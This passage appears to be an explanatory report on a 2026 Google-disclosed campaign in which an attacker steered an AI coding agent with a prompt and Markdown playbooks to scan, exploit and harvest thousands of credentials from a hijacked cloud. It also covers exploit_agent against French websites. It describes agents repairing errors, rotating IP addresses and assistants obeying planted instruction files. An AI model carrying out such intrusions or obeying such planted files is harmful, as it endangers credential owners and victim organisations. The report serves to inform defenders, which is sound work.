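# The AI-run credential theft that Google said took under six hours

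## What did Google report, and when?

In the second quarter of 2026 an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud environment (its rented computers and storage) and used it to steal thousands of other people's logins in under six hours. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of ready-made instruction files. Google made the case public on 8 September 2026 in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026). The same day, Riley (2026) reported in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* that investigators suspected a financial motive.

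### Credentials and why thieves want them

A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password. An access key is a long string of characters that one piece of software presents to another, and a login token is issued by a website after someone signs in so that they don't have to retype their password on every page. The receiving system often checks little besides the string, so a thief who copies a working key can use it until it expires or its owner cancels it. Credential harvesting means collecting many credentials at once, usually to use or sell later. The six-hour campaign yielded third-party credentials, which belonged to people or organisations other than the one whose cloud environment the attacker had entered.

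A stolen cloud credential may give a thief access to a company's data and programs, and the ability to rent more machines at the company's expense. The extent of that access depends on the credential's permissions, which attackers try to expand. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes a case in which attackers used language models to automate credential harvesting and went from a software developer's own machine to full administrative control of a cloud account in less than 72 hours. In another case in the report, North Korean attackers moved from a compromised device into a company's cloud systems and stole millions in cryptocurrency.

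Attackers also steal computing power, which AI has made expensive. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, in April found an intruder using hijacked cloud environments to start up high-performance graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, at the victim's expense. Riley mentions a suspected operation by an alleged China-linked group that ran its own AI models inside compromised cloud environments, which kept its prompts hidden from commercial AI companies.

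Thieves can also sell what they steal. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) gives the example of TeamPCP, a criminal group that makes money from its thefts through direct sales or partnerships with extortion gangs. The coverage does not connect TeamPCP with the six-hour campaign. It is unknown how the six-hour attacker intended to use the credentials. Google gave no details of what happened to them afterwards, as EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) noted.

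### From chatbot to agent

An ordinary chatbot produces text. Someone who wants a program has to copy the chatbot's code into a file, run it, and return to the chat with any error message. A coding chatbot with permission to run programs can do these steps itself. It opens and edits files, runs commands, reads the errors and tries again. A programmer can give it a broken piece of software and leave it to change the code and rerun the tests until they pass.

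A language model becomes an AI agent when tools of this kind let it act, see the result and choose its next step. A multi-agent framework is software that divides a job among several agents and passes results between them. For instance, one agent might search a set of documents while a second checks the findings and a third writes them up. Much of an agent's direction can come from instruction files, which are plain-text documents that describe what to do and how. Google calls these files playbooks, and those in the six-hour campaign were in Markdown, a simple text format that programmers use for notes and manuals.

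The same loop of acting and correcting that helps programmers also helps attackers. According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, attackers for years asked AI for a piece of malicious software or a deceptive email, then used the output themselves. An attacker with an agent instead supplies an objective and access to tools, and the agent carries out several stages of the work. ITPro and CyberInsider both call the software in the six-hour campaign "multi-agent", but neither says how many agents there were or how they divided the work. The only known components are one chatbot, one prompt, which ITPro calls "simple", and the files.

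### Who at Google saw it

Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* describes the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) as a research team inside Google that monitors emerging cyberthreats. GTIG follows groups of attackers over months and years, gives them labels such as UNC6780, and publishes the AI Threat Tracker, a series of reports on how attackers use AI. Companies call in Mandiant's investigators after a break-in to examine their systems, reading the logs and any files the intruder left behind. Google Cloud (2025) lists GTIG and Mandiant as separate teams among the contributors to its annual security forecast, but GTIG uses Mandiant's cases in its reports.

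The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) lists its sources as Mandiant's incident-response work, Gemini (Google's AI model) and GTIG's research. CyberInsider gives a similar list for September: Mandiant investigations, the tracking of attackers, and activity that Google's platform defences detected.

When attackers use Gemini, Google can see the activity from its own side and cut them off. Riley writes that an alleged China-linked espionage group tried to design an automated intrusion system with Gemini's help, but got no further than trying to build it, and that Google disabled the assets behind the effort. If attackers use another company's model, Google depends far more on what they leave on the machines they have broken into.

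The six-hour campaign was a Mandiant case. Riley writes that Mandiant's investigators traced it, and EconoTimes reports that Mandiant observed it. The coverage refers only to "an AI coding chatbot", which could be Gemini or another company's product, since Google's one-line description of the September report mentions misuse of "Gemini and other non-Google tools". Because Mandiant investigated the campaign, much of the evidence probably came from the compromised cloud environment. Such evidence is good for establishing what ran there and when, but less useful for establishing what the attacker did elsewhere beforehand, such as writing and testing the instruction files.

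Google is also the only source for these events. The press accounts rely on its text and on a statement from John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst. Google sells threat intelligence, and the September report has a link near the top for booking a demonstration. These points don't cast doubt on whether the theft took place, but they are a reason to separate the facts of the case, which Mandiant was in a position to establish, from the accompanying language about a new era.

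### The September report

The six-hour campaign is one of many cases in Google's September report, which Google's blog lists as a 44-minute read. Riley and The Hacker News both write at length about TeamPCP, which Google calls UNC6780. The group planted malicious code in the public libraries from which programmers download software. Google also described extortionists who stole companies' AI models, source code and prompts. In one case, according to Riley, the thieves took a healthcare company's drug research and its own AI model, and demanded payment to keep them private.

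In the same report, GTIG said it had separately found an exposed server running an AI reconnaissance system called "Recon", which could organise and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets, as CyberInsider reported. That figure does not apply to the six-hour campaign, for which Google said only "thousands".

In November 2025, an earlier edition of the tracker, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), announced "a new operational phase" in which attackers had gone beyond using AI for productivity and were deploying malicious software that used AI to change its behaviour while running. The February 2026 edition, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), was more measured and focused again on productivity gains in scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware. By May, Google was describing AI use on an "industrial scale". It also described how criminals had used AI to create a zero-day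 exploit that worked, meaning an attack on a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Riley writes that nobody had confirmed such a case before.

The series had already covered AI as an assistant, AI inside malware and AI as a finder of flaws. In September it added an AI system that ran a sequence of steps in a real theft, corrected its own errors and kept going. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, wrote that advanced attackers were moving beyond the earlier use of language models for reconnaissance, coding and social engineering. According to CyberInsider, GTIG's researchers stressed how quickly and independently the software had strung together hacking techniques that they did not consider new. In a statement that both ITPro and The Hacker News carried, Hultquist said that criminals like these "will gravitate to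 attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

Google qualified the claim in the same report. Riley wrote that GTIG had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. CyberInsider describes the limit more narrowly, saying GTIG had seen no attacker run a system that both discovered zero-days and exploited them from end to end without help. Google already knew about the six-hour campaign in September and, on either wording, did not count it as fully autonomous.

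### The case returns in November

The second quarter runs from April to June, so the theft was between ten weeks and a little over five months old when Google disclosed it. The specialist press covered it on 8 and 9 September. EconoTimes did not cover it until 16 October, in an article that stated the September date and also covered a start-up's announcement, made the day before, about an AI tool for checking software code.

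On 30 October, GTIG and Mandiant published Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which offers guidance on defending against intruders who use ready-made agent software. Much of that software was built for penetration testing, the authorised hacking that companies pay for to find their own weaknesses. The next tracker, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), followed on 16 November and is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Its opening sentence links to the September report for the point that attackers are moving beyond basic prompting.

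News coverage in November focused on a different operation. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, led with exploit_agent, an AI attack system whose apparent targets were French websites. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* led with the same operation three days after the report came out. Neither article mentions the six-hour campaign or adds any fact that could be about it.

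On 17 November, the morning after the new tracker appeared, IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026) presented the six-hour campaign as current news. The line beneath the headline says that the attackers let AI agents "run the break-in" and took thousands of logins in under six hours. Google had volunteered those facts in September, exactly ten weeks before the article, and the theft itself was now at least four and a half months old. "Confirms" therefore wrongly suggests that Google had just settled an open question. The only thing Google had published the day before was a report whose coverage was all about something else.

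The two operations were easy to confuse because they made headlines within about a day of each other. One headline described the first fully automated AI cyberattack, another described an AI cyberattack with almost no human intervention, and both credited Google. Anyone who took them for the same event would have concluded that Russian-speaking hackers stole thousands of logins from French websites in six hours, which Google never said. In its September report, Google described the theft and said that attackers had not yet been seen automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws without a person. Ten weeks later, in November, Google wrote that it had seen this "for the first time", so it could not have meant the theft.

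## How did the campaign work, step by step?

The attacker broke into the organisation's cloud environment and then set up the coding chatbot there. The resulting system scanned for vulnerable computers elsewhere and collected credentials. It fixed errors as they arose and kept changing the network addresses it sent traffic from.

Google did not identify the attacker or the organisation, as EconoTimes noted, and none of the coverage names the model behind the chatbot, the flaws the attacker exploited, the cloud provider or the date. Without the model's name, outsiders can't tell whether an AI company could have seen the attacker's requests. Details of the flaws would show whether fixes were already available, and the provider's name would give some idea of the safeguards the attacker had to get past. An exact date would show which AI models existed at the time.

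### The break-in

A cloud environment gives an intruder computers, a fast internet connection and network addresses that lead back to someone else. To run the campaign from there, the attacker must have been able to start programs and send traffic out, which requires more access than reading stored files.

Google has not said how the attacker got in. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises a case from Google's September report in which an intruder entered a different company's cloud using an exposed access token for GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Leaked tokens are a common way into cloud systems, but there is no evidence that the attacker in the six-hour theft used one.

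Press accounts disagree about whether AI agents carried out the break-in. ITPro first says that attackers used agents to compromise the cloud resource, but later says that the attacker compromised the organisation's cloud in order to deploy the agents. Riley writes that the attacker "first broke into" the cloud infrastructure and then assembled the framework, and EconoTimes also says the access came before the prompt.

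The attacker almost certainly broke in before setting up the framework that Google described. ITPro's opening sentence seems to condense the longer account below it, and no other outlet credits the agents with the initial break-in. AI may still have helped the attacker get in, since the method is unknown.

### The chatbot and its instruction files

After gaining access, the attacker built the framework from the chatbot, the prompt and the instruction files. Google has not said how long the prompt was or whether the attacker sent other prompts.

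It is also unclear from the coverage where the model ran, or whether an AI company noticed anything during the campaign. A coding chatbot is usually a small program on the user's machine that edits files and runs commands, directed by a model in the AI company's data centre. If the attacker used a commercial product of this kind, the requests passed through that company's servers, but no AI company would have seen them if the attacker ran an open model on the victim's machines.

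Instruction files are an ordinary part of software work. A coding agent typically starts a session knowing little about the project. Its user can keep a file beside the code that explains how the code is organised, which tests to run and which parts to leave alone, and have the agent read it before starting. This is easier than explaining the same things every session. Engineers wrote similar documents for each other long before AI. A server team may keep a playbook of steps to follow when something breaks, so that whoever is on duty at night doesn't have to wake the person who designed the system.

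Many coding tools load these files without the user asking. Techzine's *Google*, a news article on the September report, describes how the criminal group TeamPCP exploited this. Its malware hid files in folders that AI assistants read automatically, and the files directed the assistants to run the group's programs without the developer noticing. TeamPCP hijacked other people's assistants, while the six-hour attacker directed their own chatbot, but both relied on an agent's general tendency to follow written directions it finds in the expected place.

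This feature lets agents use an expert's methods when the expert is absent. An expert who runs an attack by hand has to be at the keyboard and can attend to only a few things at once. If the expert writes the method down, an agent can consult it at every step, at any hour, and many agents can follow the same files at the same time. The files can also be passed to someone who could never have written them.

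Attackers have long stored expertise in scripts, which are programs that carry out a fixed list of commands. Whoever writes a script has to anticipate each situation and write code for it. Plain-language instructions can leave much of that work to the model. A software team, for example, might write an instruction to run the tests and fix whatever fails, without listing every possible failure. Such instructions are easier to reuse in an unfamiliar environment, such as a cloud account the attacker has just entered.

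The files may partly explain how the attacker could work at a scale and speed that ITPro says is more typical of larger groups with more resources. But it isn't known whether the attacker was one person. Techzine refers to a "hacker collective" and The Hacker News to a hacking group, while most of the coverage says "actor", which could mean either. It also isn't known who wrote the files. The attacker could have written them, bought them or had a chatbot draft them.

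Even the names of the files are uncertain. Techzine gives two, AGENTS.md and KNOWLEDGE.md, but CyberInsider lists files with those names on the server that ran Recon, the separate reconnaissance system that Google also described in September. CyberInsider is more likely to be right because it gives the names in a longer list of what was on that server. Techzine's article doesn't mention Recon and may have merged the two cases. It is also possible that both operations used the names. AGENTS.md is a standard name that many coding tools look for, so a match would be weak evidence that the same people were behind both.

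### Scanning for vulnerable systems

The chatbot's first large task was to build what ITPro and CyberInsider call a pipeline, a chain of programs that each pass their results to the next. This one began by looking for vulnerable systems and ended by producing credentials.

Vulnerability scanning means checking many computers for known weaknesses. A scanner contacts each machine, uses the reply to identify the software version it is running, and checks that version against a list of those with known flaws. Security teams scan their own networks to find machines that need updating. Attackers use the same method to narrow a huge number of possible targets to the few worth attacking. Most machines will not have the flaw, but a scan that covers enough of them will usually find some that do.

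According to ITPro, the instruction files let the AI manage the scanning pipeline by itself. The chatbot may have written new scanning software, but it more likely installed existing tools and connected them. Free scanners are widely available, and CyberInsider describes the general trend in Google's report as agents "coordinating established tools". Google has not said how many systems the agents scanned, how they chose them, or what share was vulnerable.

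The public accounts also go straight from scanning to harvesting, skipping a step. A scan only shows that a system is probably vulnerable, and someone or something then has to exploit the flaw to get at the data. The clearest reference to that step comes from GTIG's Hultquist, who called the operation a "mass exploitation campaign" in the statement that The Hacker News carried. His phrase suggests that the agents attacked software flaws and did not just collect passwords left in public view.

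The flaws were probably already known, because GTIG did not consider the campaign's techniques new. An attacker in a hurry has little need for a zero-day, as many organisations take weeks or months to install a vendor's fix, and their machines remain exposed to a publicly known flaw until they do.

### Collecting the credentials

The campaign next used its access to vulnerable systems to collect credentials. Servers often store these because programs need them to connect to one another. A shop's website, for example, may hold one key for its database, another for its payment company and a third for the service that sends receipts. An intruder who can read the website's settings gets all three at once, so the thousands of credentials in the six-hour campaign did not necessarily come from thousands of computers.

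Google has not said what kinds of credentials the agents took or where they found them, but a similar operation gives some idea of what this stage can look like. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed*, published in April 2026, describes a server that an attacker had left open to view. The attacker had collected tens of thousands of the settings files in which programmers store passwords and keys. These contained credentials for AI services, cloud accounts, payment systems, messaging services and databases. The attacker also seems to have tested the credentials and picked out the most useful.

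That attacker had help from two AI tools, the coding agent Claude Code and an agent program called OpenClaw. According to The DFIR Report, the attacker used both routinely to troubleshoot, coordinate and improve the collection process. Nothing connects the case with the six-hour campaign, but both have the same basic design: software scans for weaknesses and gathers secrets in bulk, while AI keeps the process working. The main difference in the published descriptions is that this attacker worked with the tools day after day, while the six-hour campaign was finished within hours.

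Criminals have more often collected logins in bulk with infostealers, malicious programs that copy whatever passwords are saved on the computers they infect. Mitchell quotes GTIG on an operation that marked a move from "passive, endpoint-focused infostealers to offensive agentic harvesting", in which agents search for credentials. The article doesn't make clear whether GTIG meant the six-hour campaign or Recon, and the description fits both.

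It is also unclear whether anyone checked that the stolen logins worked. Recon could validate the secrets it held, but no account of the six-hour campaign mentions a similar step. Bulk collections normally include some expired keys, duplicates, and dummy values that programmers use as placeholders. Some of the stolen credentials may therefore have been useless to the attacker.

### Repairing errors

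Large scans often run into problems. Machines fail to answer or send back something unexpected, a tool needs a program that isn't installed, or a disk fills up. A script can handle the problems its author foresaw, but any other problem makes it stop or continue with bad data until a person notices.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), quoted by Gizmodo, says that scripts have "long been a staple" for attackers, who are now upgrading them into systems that can reason through a task and make decisions as they go. In the six-hour campaign, ITPro reports, the AI carried out "real-time troubleshooting" without manual intervention. Programmers work the same way, reading an error and trying again.

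This ability probably saved the attacker a lot of time. Google has not said how often the system failed or how long it took to recover, but as an illustration, suppose that a pipeline breaks 20 times while it is being built and first used. A person who needs 15 minutes to notice and fix each fault would spend five hours on repairs, which is most of the time the whole campaign lasted. An agent that fixes each fault in one minute would spend 20 minutes. eSecurity Planet similarly suggests that the biggest effect of AI may be to shorten the time between successful steps.

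The outlets differ slightly on how much human involvement there was. Riley writes that troubleshooting "ran without an operator", but CyberInsider says only that the agents did not need continuous human input, and Mitchell that there was "little manual input". The last two descriptions allow for occasional human involvement, so the campaign may have been less autonomous than Riley's wording suggests. None of the outlets says whether the agents ever got stuck or whether any of their repairs made things worse.

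### Sending the traffic from the victim's addresses

Every machine on the internet sends traffic from an IP address, a number that other machines use to send replies. If one address contacts a website thousands of times in a few minutes, the website's security software can block it. Security companies also share lists of addresses used in attacks, and many organisations block all traffic from those addresses.

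IP rotation gets around these defences by changing the address at intervals. Each new address starts with a clean record, and the scan is harder to recognise because it seems to come from many unrelated machines. Rotation also makes an attack harder to investigate, since investigators have to work out that the different addresses belong to one operation. Attackers have rotated addresses for years, often by renting access to large pools of them. In this case, Google reported that the AI handled the rotation itself. Google did not say how often the address changed or how many addresses the attacker had.

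The traffic came from the cloud environment that the attacker had broken into. Cloud providers assign customers addresses from large blocks, and the customers' websites, apps and backups send traffic from those addresses. A company that receives a connection from one of them has little reason to be suspicious, because much of its normal traffic comes from the same blocks. It can't easily refuse a whole block either, since that would cut off services it depends on. It could much more easily refuse traffic from a little-known hosting company with a record of tolerating criminals.

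Google called the addresses legitimate, according to EconoTimes, and they did belong to a real provider and a real customer. But the traffic was still a scan, and a target that looked at what the connections were doing, not just where they came from, could have recognised it. CyberInsider says only that the arrangement "potentially" made the traffic harder to tell apart from normal activity.

The arrangement also saved the attacker money and trouble. As eSecurity Planet points out, attackers who route traffic through a hijacked cloud don't need to build their own infrastructure. Renting servers normally means opening an account and paying for it, both of which can leave a trail, but here the attacker used the victim's account and the victim was billed.

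Every system that the agents scanned logged the attack as coming from the organisation that owned the cloud environment. Complaints about such traffic usually go to the cloud provider, which passes them to the customer and may suspend the account. The environment's IP addresses may end up on shared blocklists, which can cause the organisation's own emails and connections to fail. The organisation may also have to explain the attack to the owners of the scanned systems. Google has not said whether any of these consequences followed, or whether the organisation learned of the break-in from its own monitoring or from a complaint.

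*Hackers are creating AI frameworks for mass credential theft*, dev.ua's summary of a report by the security news site BleepingComputer, says the agents sent traffic through "other compromised cloud environments". That would mean the attacker had broken into several organisations before or during the campaign. Riley, ITPro and EconoTimes all describe a single environment, so the difference is probably an error in dev.ua's summary.

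### When did the six hours start?

News coverage is inconsistent about what the six hours include. eSecurity Planet quotes Google as saying that attackers completed "an agent-enabled mass credential harvesting campaign in under six hours", which leaves unclear whether that time includes the break-in.

On one reading, the six hours include the break-in. ITPro reports in its opening sentence that the compromise of the cloud resource, the planning, the building and the harvesting took less than six hours in total. Mitchell's description of a cloud compromise that "led to" a harvesting campaign in less than six hours can be read the same way. If this is correct, the organisation had less than six hours to notice the intrusion and respond before the theft was over.

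On the other reading, the six hours began when the attacker, already inside the cloud environment, set the chatbot to work. ITPro's longer account supports this, since it says the attacker used the chatbot, the prompt and the instructions to "plan, build, and execute" the campaign in less than six hours. In that case, the attacker could have been inside for days or weeks beforehand. Intruders often wait before they use their access, and some buy it from other criminals who broke in earlier.

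Mitchell's other article on the report shows how the confusion could have arisen. It says that the attackers compromised a cloud resource, "then planned, built and executed" the campaign in less than six hours. The six hours could include the break-in or start after it. The second reading is more likely because it fits both Google's quoted phrase and the more detailed of ITPro's two versions. Google could settle the question by publishing the time of the break-in.

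The sources have a smaller disagreement about what had happened by the end of the six hours. CyberInsider writes that the attacker built and launched the operation in less than six hours, and dev.ua also uses the word "launched". Taken literally, this would mean the harvesting had only just begun by then. But Hultquist said the criminals "conducted" the campaign in six hours, and The Hacker News says they compromised the thousands of credentials within that time. The six hours therefore seem to include all of the harvesting.

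Neither reading includes the time spent preparing the instruction files. ITPro and Riley both describe the files as "preconfigured", so they existed before the chatbot started work. Writing and testing them could have taken an afternoon or several months, and the attacker may have used them in earlier operations that nobody has linked to this one. A second campaign with the same files would not need that preparation.

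## Who was hit, and were any victims in France?

None of the coverage of the six-hour campaign names a victim or a country, or gives the exact number of stolen credentials. Some victims could be in France, since large scans usually reach machines in many countries, but nobody has published evidence that any are. The French websites in the November headlines are from a different case involving exploit_agent, an AI attack system that Google's researchers found on an exposed server.

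The six-hour campaign harmed both the organisation that lost control of its cloud environment and the owners of the thousands of credentials the agents collected.

### The organisation that lost its cloud

Press accounts describe the victim only as an organisation, so it could be a business, a university or a public body of any size. It was probably a client of Mandiant. Incident-response firms normally keep their clients' names confidential, so the name would become public only if the organisation or a regulator disclosed it.

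The law may not have required victims to report the attack. European Union data protection rules, for example, require an organisation to notify a regulator when it loses personal data, and US stock market rules require listed companies to disclose incidents that matter to investors. An organisation whose computers an attacker merely used for a few hours might meet neither condition.

It is unclear whether the attacker also took anything from the organisation itself, because the coverage mentions only third-party credentials. An intruder who can run programs in a cloud environment can often read some of the data and keys stored there, so the organisation would have had to find out what the attacker could see and replace any exposed keys.

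### The owners of the stolen credentials

The Hacker News reports the theft of "thousands of third-party credentials", and no other account is more precise. The agents scanned for vulnerable systems and then harvested credentials, so most of the owners probably had no connection with the organisation, even as customers.

The number of stolen credentials is a poor guide to the number of victims. If, for example, the agents took 5,000 credentials and found ten on each vulnerable server, the credentials would have come from 500 servers, and one company might own several of those. The number of people affected could also be far higher than 5,000, because one key to a shop's database can expose every customer's records.

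Who was hit also depends on which kind of credential the agents mostly took. Passwords that people chose belong to individuals, who may use the same password elsewhere. Access keys from servers belong to companies, and their theft puts at risk the people whose data the keys protect.

There is no account of whether Google or Mandiant warned the owners. Warning them would require a copy of the stolen list, or logs detailed enough to reconstruct it, and the attacker may have left neither behind. Owners who weren't warned had little reason to cancel working keys, so some credentials could have remained usable long after the theft.

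### What thieves do with stolen logins

Google suspects that the attacker wanted money, and its November report describes a way of making it that has grown with the AI industry. According to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026), criminals steal access to paid AI services and sell it to other users at a discount. AI companies usually charge for each request, so the owner of the stolen key is billed for the buyer's use.

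Attackers also break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI systems there. Matthews reports that some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and the total reached $1 million in the most serious cases. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, attributes the same figures to Mandiant and says the industry calls the practice "LLMjacking", after the large language models (LLMs) the thieves want to use. Neither article connects these charges with the six-hour campaign, but the amounts give an idea of what one working key can be worth.

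A stolen login can also lead to others. Someone who controls an email account can often reset the passwords of every service registered to that address. Companies' systems have similar connections. In the Google Cloud case in which attackers went from a developer's machine to full control of a cloud account, the cloud platform had been set up to accept logins approved by a tool that automatically tests and releases software. The attackers abused that trust to enter the platform through the tool.

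For this reason, the damage from a bulk theft can be very uneven. Most of the credentials may be worthless, while a few give access to an entire company. A thief who doesn't want to sort them can sell them all to someone who will. The break-in may then happen months later, with nothing to show the victim where the login came from.

### The 23,800 secrets on the Recon dashboard

Google's September report also gives a much more exact figure, more than 23,800 stolen secrets, but for a different case. CyberInsider reported that figure for Recon, an AI reconnaissance system whose control screen carried that name. "Secrets" are passwords, keys and other strings that a program has to keep private, so the word means nearly the same as "credentials".

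The number should not be read as the total for the six-hour campaign, because the evidence for each came from a different source. Researchers found Recon on a server its operator had left open, while Mandiant traced the campaign during an investigation of a break-in.

The two figures also measure different things. "Thousands" is what one campaign stole within six hours, while the Recon figure is the size of a collection that its operator could have built up over months, from several operations or from lists bought from other criminals. Even if the same people were behind both, the collection could include secrets they obtained before or after the six-hour campaign.

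The 23,800 credentials and the six-hour time come from different cases, so combining them would also distort the campaign's speed. It would produce a baseless rate of almost 4,000 credentials an hour, or about 66 a minute.

### What exploit_agent does

The operators of exploit_agent made a similar mistake to Recon's operator. Bayard (2026), in *Google a découvert des agents IA pirates à l'assaut de plusieurs sites*, writes that the investigation began when researchers found a malicious server the attackers had left accessible online. Otto calls it a staging server, a machine where attackers keep their tools and stolen data during an operation, and the researchers found both on it.

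The system exploits the fact that a security fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Software companies fix flaws by releasing a patch, a changed version of the code. Anyone who has the old and new versions can compare them. If the new version adds a check on who may open a certain page, for example, the old version probably let anyone open it. Websites that haven't installed the patch still have the flaw.

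Attackers and security researchers have compared patches by hand for decades. It takes skill and patience, because most changes in an update have nothing to do with security, and anyone who finds a flaw must still write a program that exploits it. According to Otto, exploit_agent links several AI agents that do this work continuously for widely used software. When a patch appears, the system infers what the change reveals, drafts an exploit and launches it.

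GTIG's Hultquist told the press that working backwards from a patch is much easier than finding an unknown flaw, or zero-day, Bayard reports. But the approach works against a website only after the software company releases the patch and before the site's owner installs it.

Google published a screenshot of the system at work. Leclerc (2026), in *Un seuil important a été dépassé*, writes that it shows exploit_agent going through the code of Spectra, an add-on for WordPress, the world's most widely used software for building websites. An attacker who finds a flaw in a popular add-on can try it on many sites. But Lazzaroni points out that the screenshot does not prove that Spectra had an exploitable flaw, and none of the coverage reports that the French websites used Spectra.

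Otto writes that the agents ran on a mix of frontier language models, the most advanced available, and "locally hosted" ones, meaning they ran on machines the operators controlled, where no AI company could cut them off.

The server also held scripts for later stages of an attack. Otto lists scripts for exploring a network from the inside, guessing passwords and installing webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells. Its author evidently expected to break into servers that other criminals had already reached, which makes sense for someone attacking publicly known flaws that anyone can exploit.

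No account of the six-hour campaign mentions comparing patches, and the coverage of exploit_agent gives no figure for stolen credentials or duration for any attack.

### The evidence about French websites

According to Otto, victim data on the exposed server "pointed to targeting of French websites in the media, entertainment and education sectors". Bayard quotes Google as saying in its November report that the attackers were particularly interested in such sites. Loupia (2026), in *Google a repéré des pirates*, also describes them as interested mainly in French media and education sites.

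An attacker may list a website as a target and never try to break in, or may launch an exploit that fails. Matthews and Bayard both report Google's finding that some AI-generated exploits did not work. Matthews writes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the operators had successfully attacked with exploit_agent, and Lazzaroni writes that the researchers did not confirm that all the French targets had been compromised.

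At least one French website probably lost data. Matthews and Bayard both write that the server contained data stolen from victims, so some of the attacks had succeeded, and Otto's account suggests that the French connection came from that same data. But the coverage doesn't describe the data, which could refer to French sites for another reason, such as a list of future targets.

It is also unclear what makes a website French. Bayard refers to sites based in France, while the other accounts call them French. A site can have a French owner and run on a server in Ireland, or publish in French from Belgium. A large newspaper or a state school would be easy to classify, but the three sectors also include game sites, streaming services and private tutoring companies, many of which operate across borders.

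No named victim has turned up in French press coverage, nor has any statement about exploit_agent from ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency. Lazzaroni cites ANSSI about separate incidents that affected 25 of France's 30 regional education authorities between July and September 2026. The same article mentions the theft of identity data on 22 million people from Maileva, a brand of the postal group La Poste.

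Lazzaroni warns that nothing shows AI agents were behind the education incidents or the Maileva theft. The education incidents could easily be mistaken for exploit_agent's work because the country and one of the sectors match, and because they happened shortly before Google's November report. But schools and education authorities are frequent targets for ordinary criminals, so a shared sector is weak evidence of a connection.

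French organisations may have been hit despite the public silence. A website's owner may not know about a break-in, or may have told only the authorities. French organisations report losses of personal data to the country's privacy regulator, which does not usually publish their names. ANSSI also often helps victims without announcing it. Google may have warned the affected sites privately, though none of the coverage mentions this.

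Some of the coverage went further than the evidence. The body of Leclerc's 3 December article says that exploit_agent targeted French sites and that Google did not name them. But the line beneath the headline says that an AI hacked French sites on its own. Readers who saw only that line would have thought that several break-ins were confirmed.

The headline of the same article says hackers "abandoned" the AI ("abandonnée"). Leclerc credits the story to the technology site Les Numériques, which had used "lâchée". Here that almost certainly meant "let loose", though it can also mean "dropped". The criminals deliberately set the tool on its targets, but "abandonnée" implies that they left it behind and it went on attacking by itself, which is not what Google described.

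### The Russian-language clues

Google's evidence about the operators of exploit_agent is linguistic. According to Otto, the code contained comments in Russian. Comments are notes for human readers that the computer ignores when it runs the program, so programmers tend to write them in whatever language they find easiest.

Otto singles out a configuration file, where a user enters a program's settings. The file contained an instruction to enter the access keys for "auto-exploitation" there and not in a chat. This suggests that the author expected somebody else to use the tool. An AI coding assistant may also have written the file, since assistants often tell users not to paste keys into a conversation. In that case, the Russian would probably reflect the language the operator used to instruct the assistant.

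Either way, it is reasonable to think that someone who worked on the tool reads Russian, but much harder to say where that person lives or whom they work for. Russian is widely spoken in Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and other countries, and by emigrants all over the world. The operators could also have bought or copied code from a Russian speaker. Comments are also among the easiest clues to fake, since anyone can add them with a translation program.

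Otto and Bayard both report that Google named no group or state. Otto's headline calls the hackers "Russian-speaking", which the evidence supports. Bayard goes a little further and writes that they may come from Russia, but immediately adds that Google has not attributed the operation to anyone. Some readers will shorten "Russian-speaking hackers" to "Russian hackers" and may then blame the Russian government, but the coverage contains no evidence that it was involved.

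None of the published clues about the attacker concern language. The instruction files might contain linguistic evidence, since they were written in ordinary language, but Google has not said which language.

### How the two operations become one story

In the coverage, the French targets and the Russian-language clues belong only to exploit_agent. The table sets out the published facts about each operation.

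| | Six-hour campaign | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|
| Google's report | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Source of the evidence | Mandiant's investigation of a cloud break-in | An exposed server |
| Method | Scanning for vulnerable systems and harvesting credentials | Comparing software before and after patches, then launching exploits |
| What the attackers took | Thousands of third-party credentials | Victim data, amount undisclosed |
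| Time taken | Under six hours | Not reported |
| Location of victims | Not reported | Signs of French targets |
| Clues about the attacker | Suspected financial motive | Russian-language comments and configuration file |

The two cases are easy to merge because the September story has a number and a time but no place or hint of who was responsible, while the November story has a place and a language but no number or time. Someone who half remembers the first story while reading the second can combine them into a complete, convincing account of an attack that Google never described.

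Nothing in the November headlines, such as Bayard's about AI agents attacking French sites, indicates that they concern a new case, so a reader could reasonably take them for further details of the old one.

The November report also describes other attacks, whose targets could be confused with exploit_agent's. Matthews writes that an AI framework called CAIRN appeared in intrusions against organisations including some in the US aerospace sector. Somebody also used a tool based on another system, PentAGI, to scan organisations across Asia. The coverage treats these and exploit_agent as separate activities involving different tools, not as a single worldwide campaign.

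The evidence does not rule out a connection between exploit_agent and the six-hour campaign. One group could have carried out both, and the thousands of stolen credentials could include some from French websites. To establish a link, investigators would need something the two operations shared, such as a server, distinctive code or stolen credentials. The coverage reports no such overlap.

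## How much of the attack ran without a person?

AI agents did most of the work during the six hours, including the scanning, the repairs and the collection of credentials. A person chose to commit the theft, and probably also broke into the cloud environment and wrote the prompt. It is unknown who wrote the instruction files or whether anyone watched the agents at work.

### Who did what

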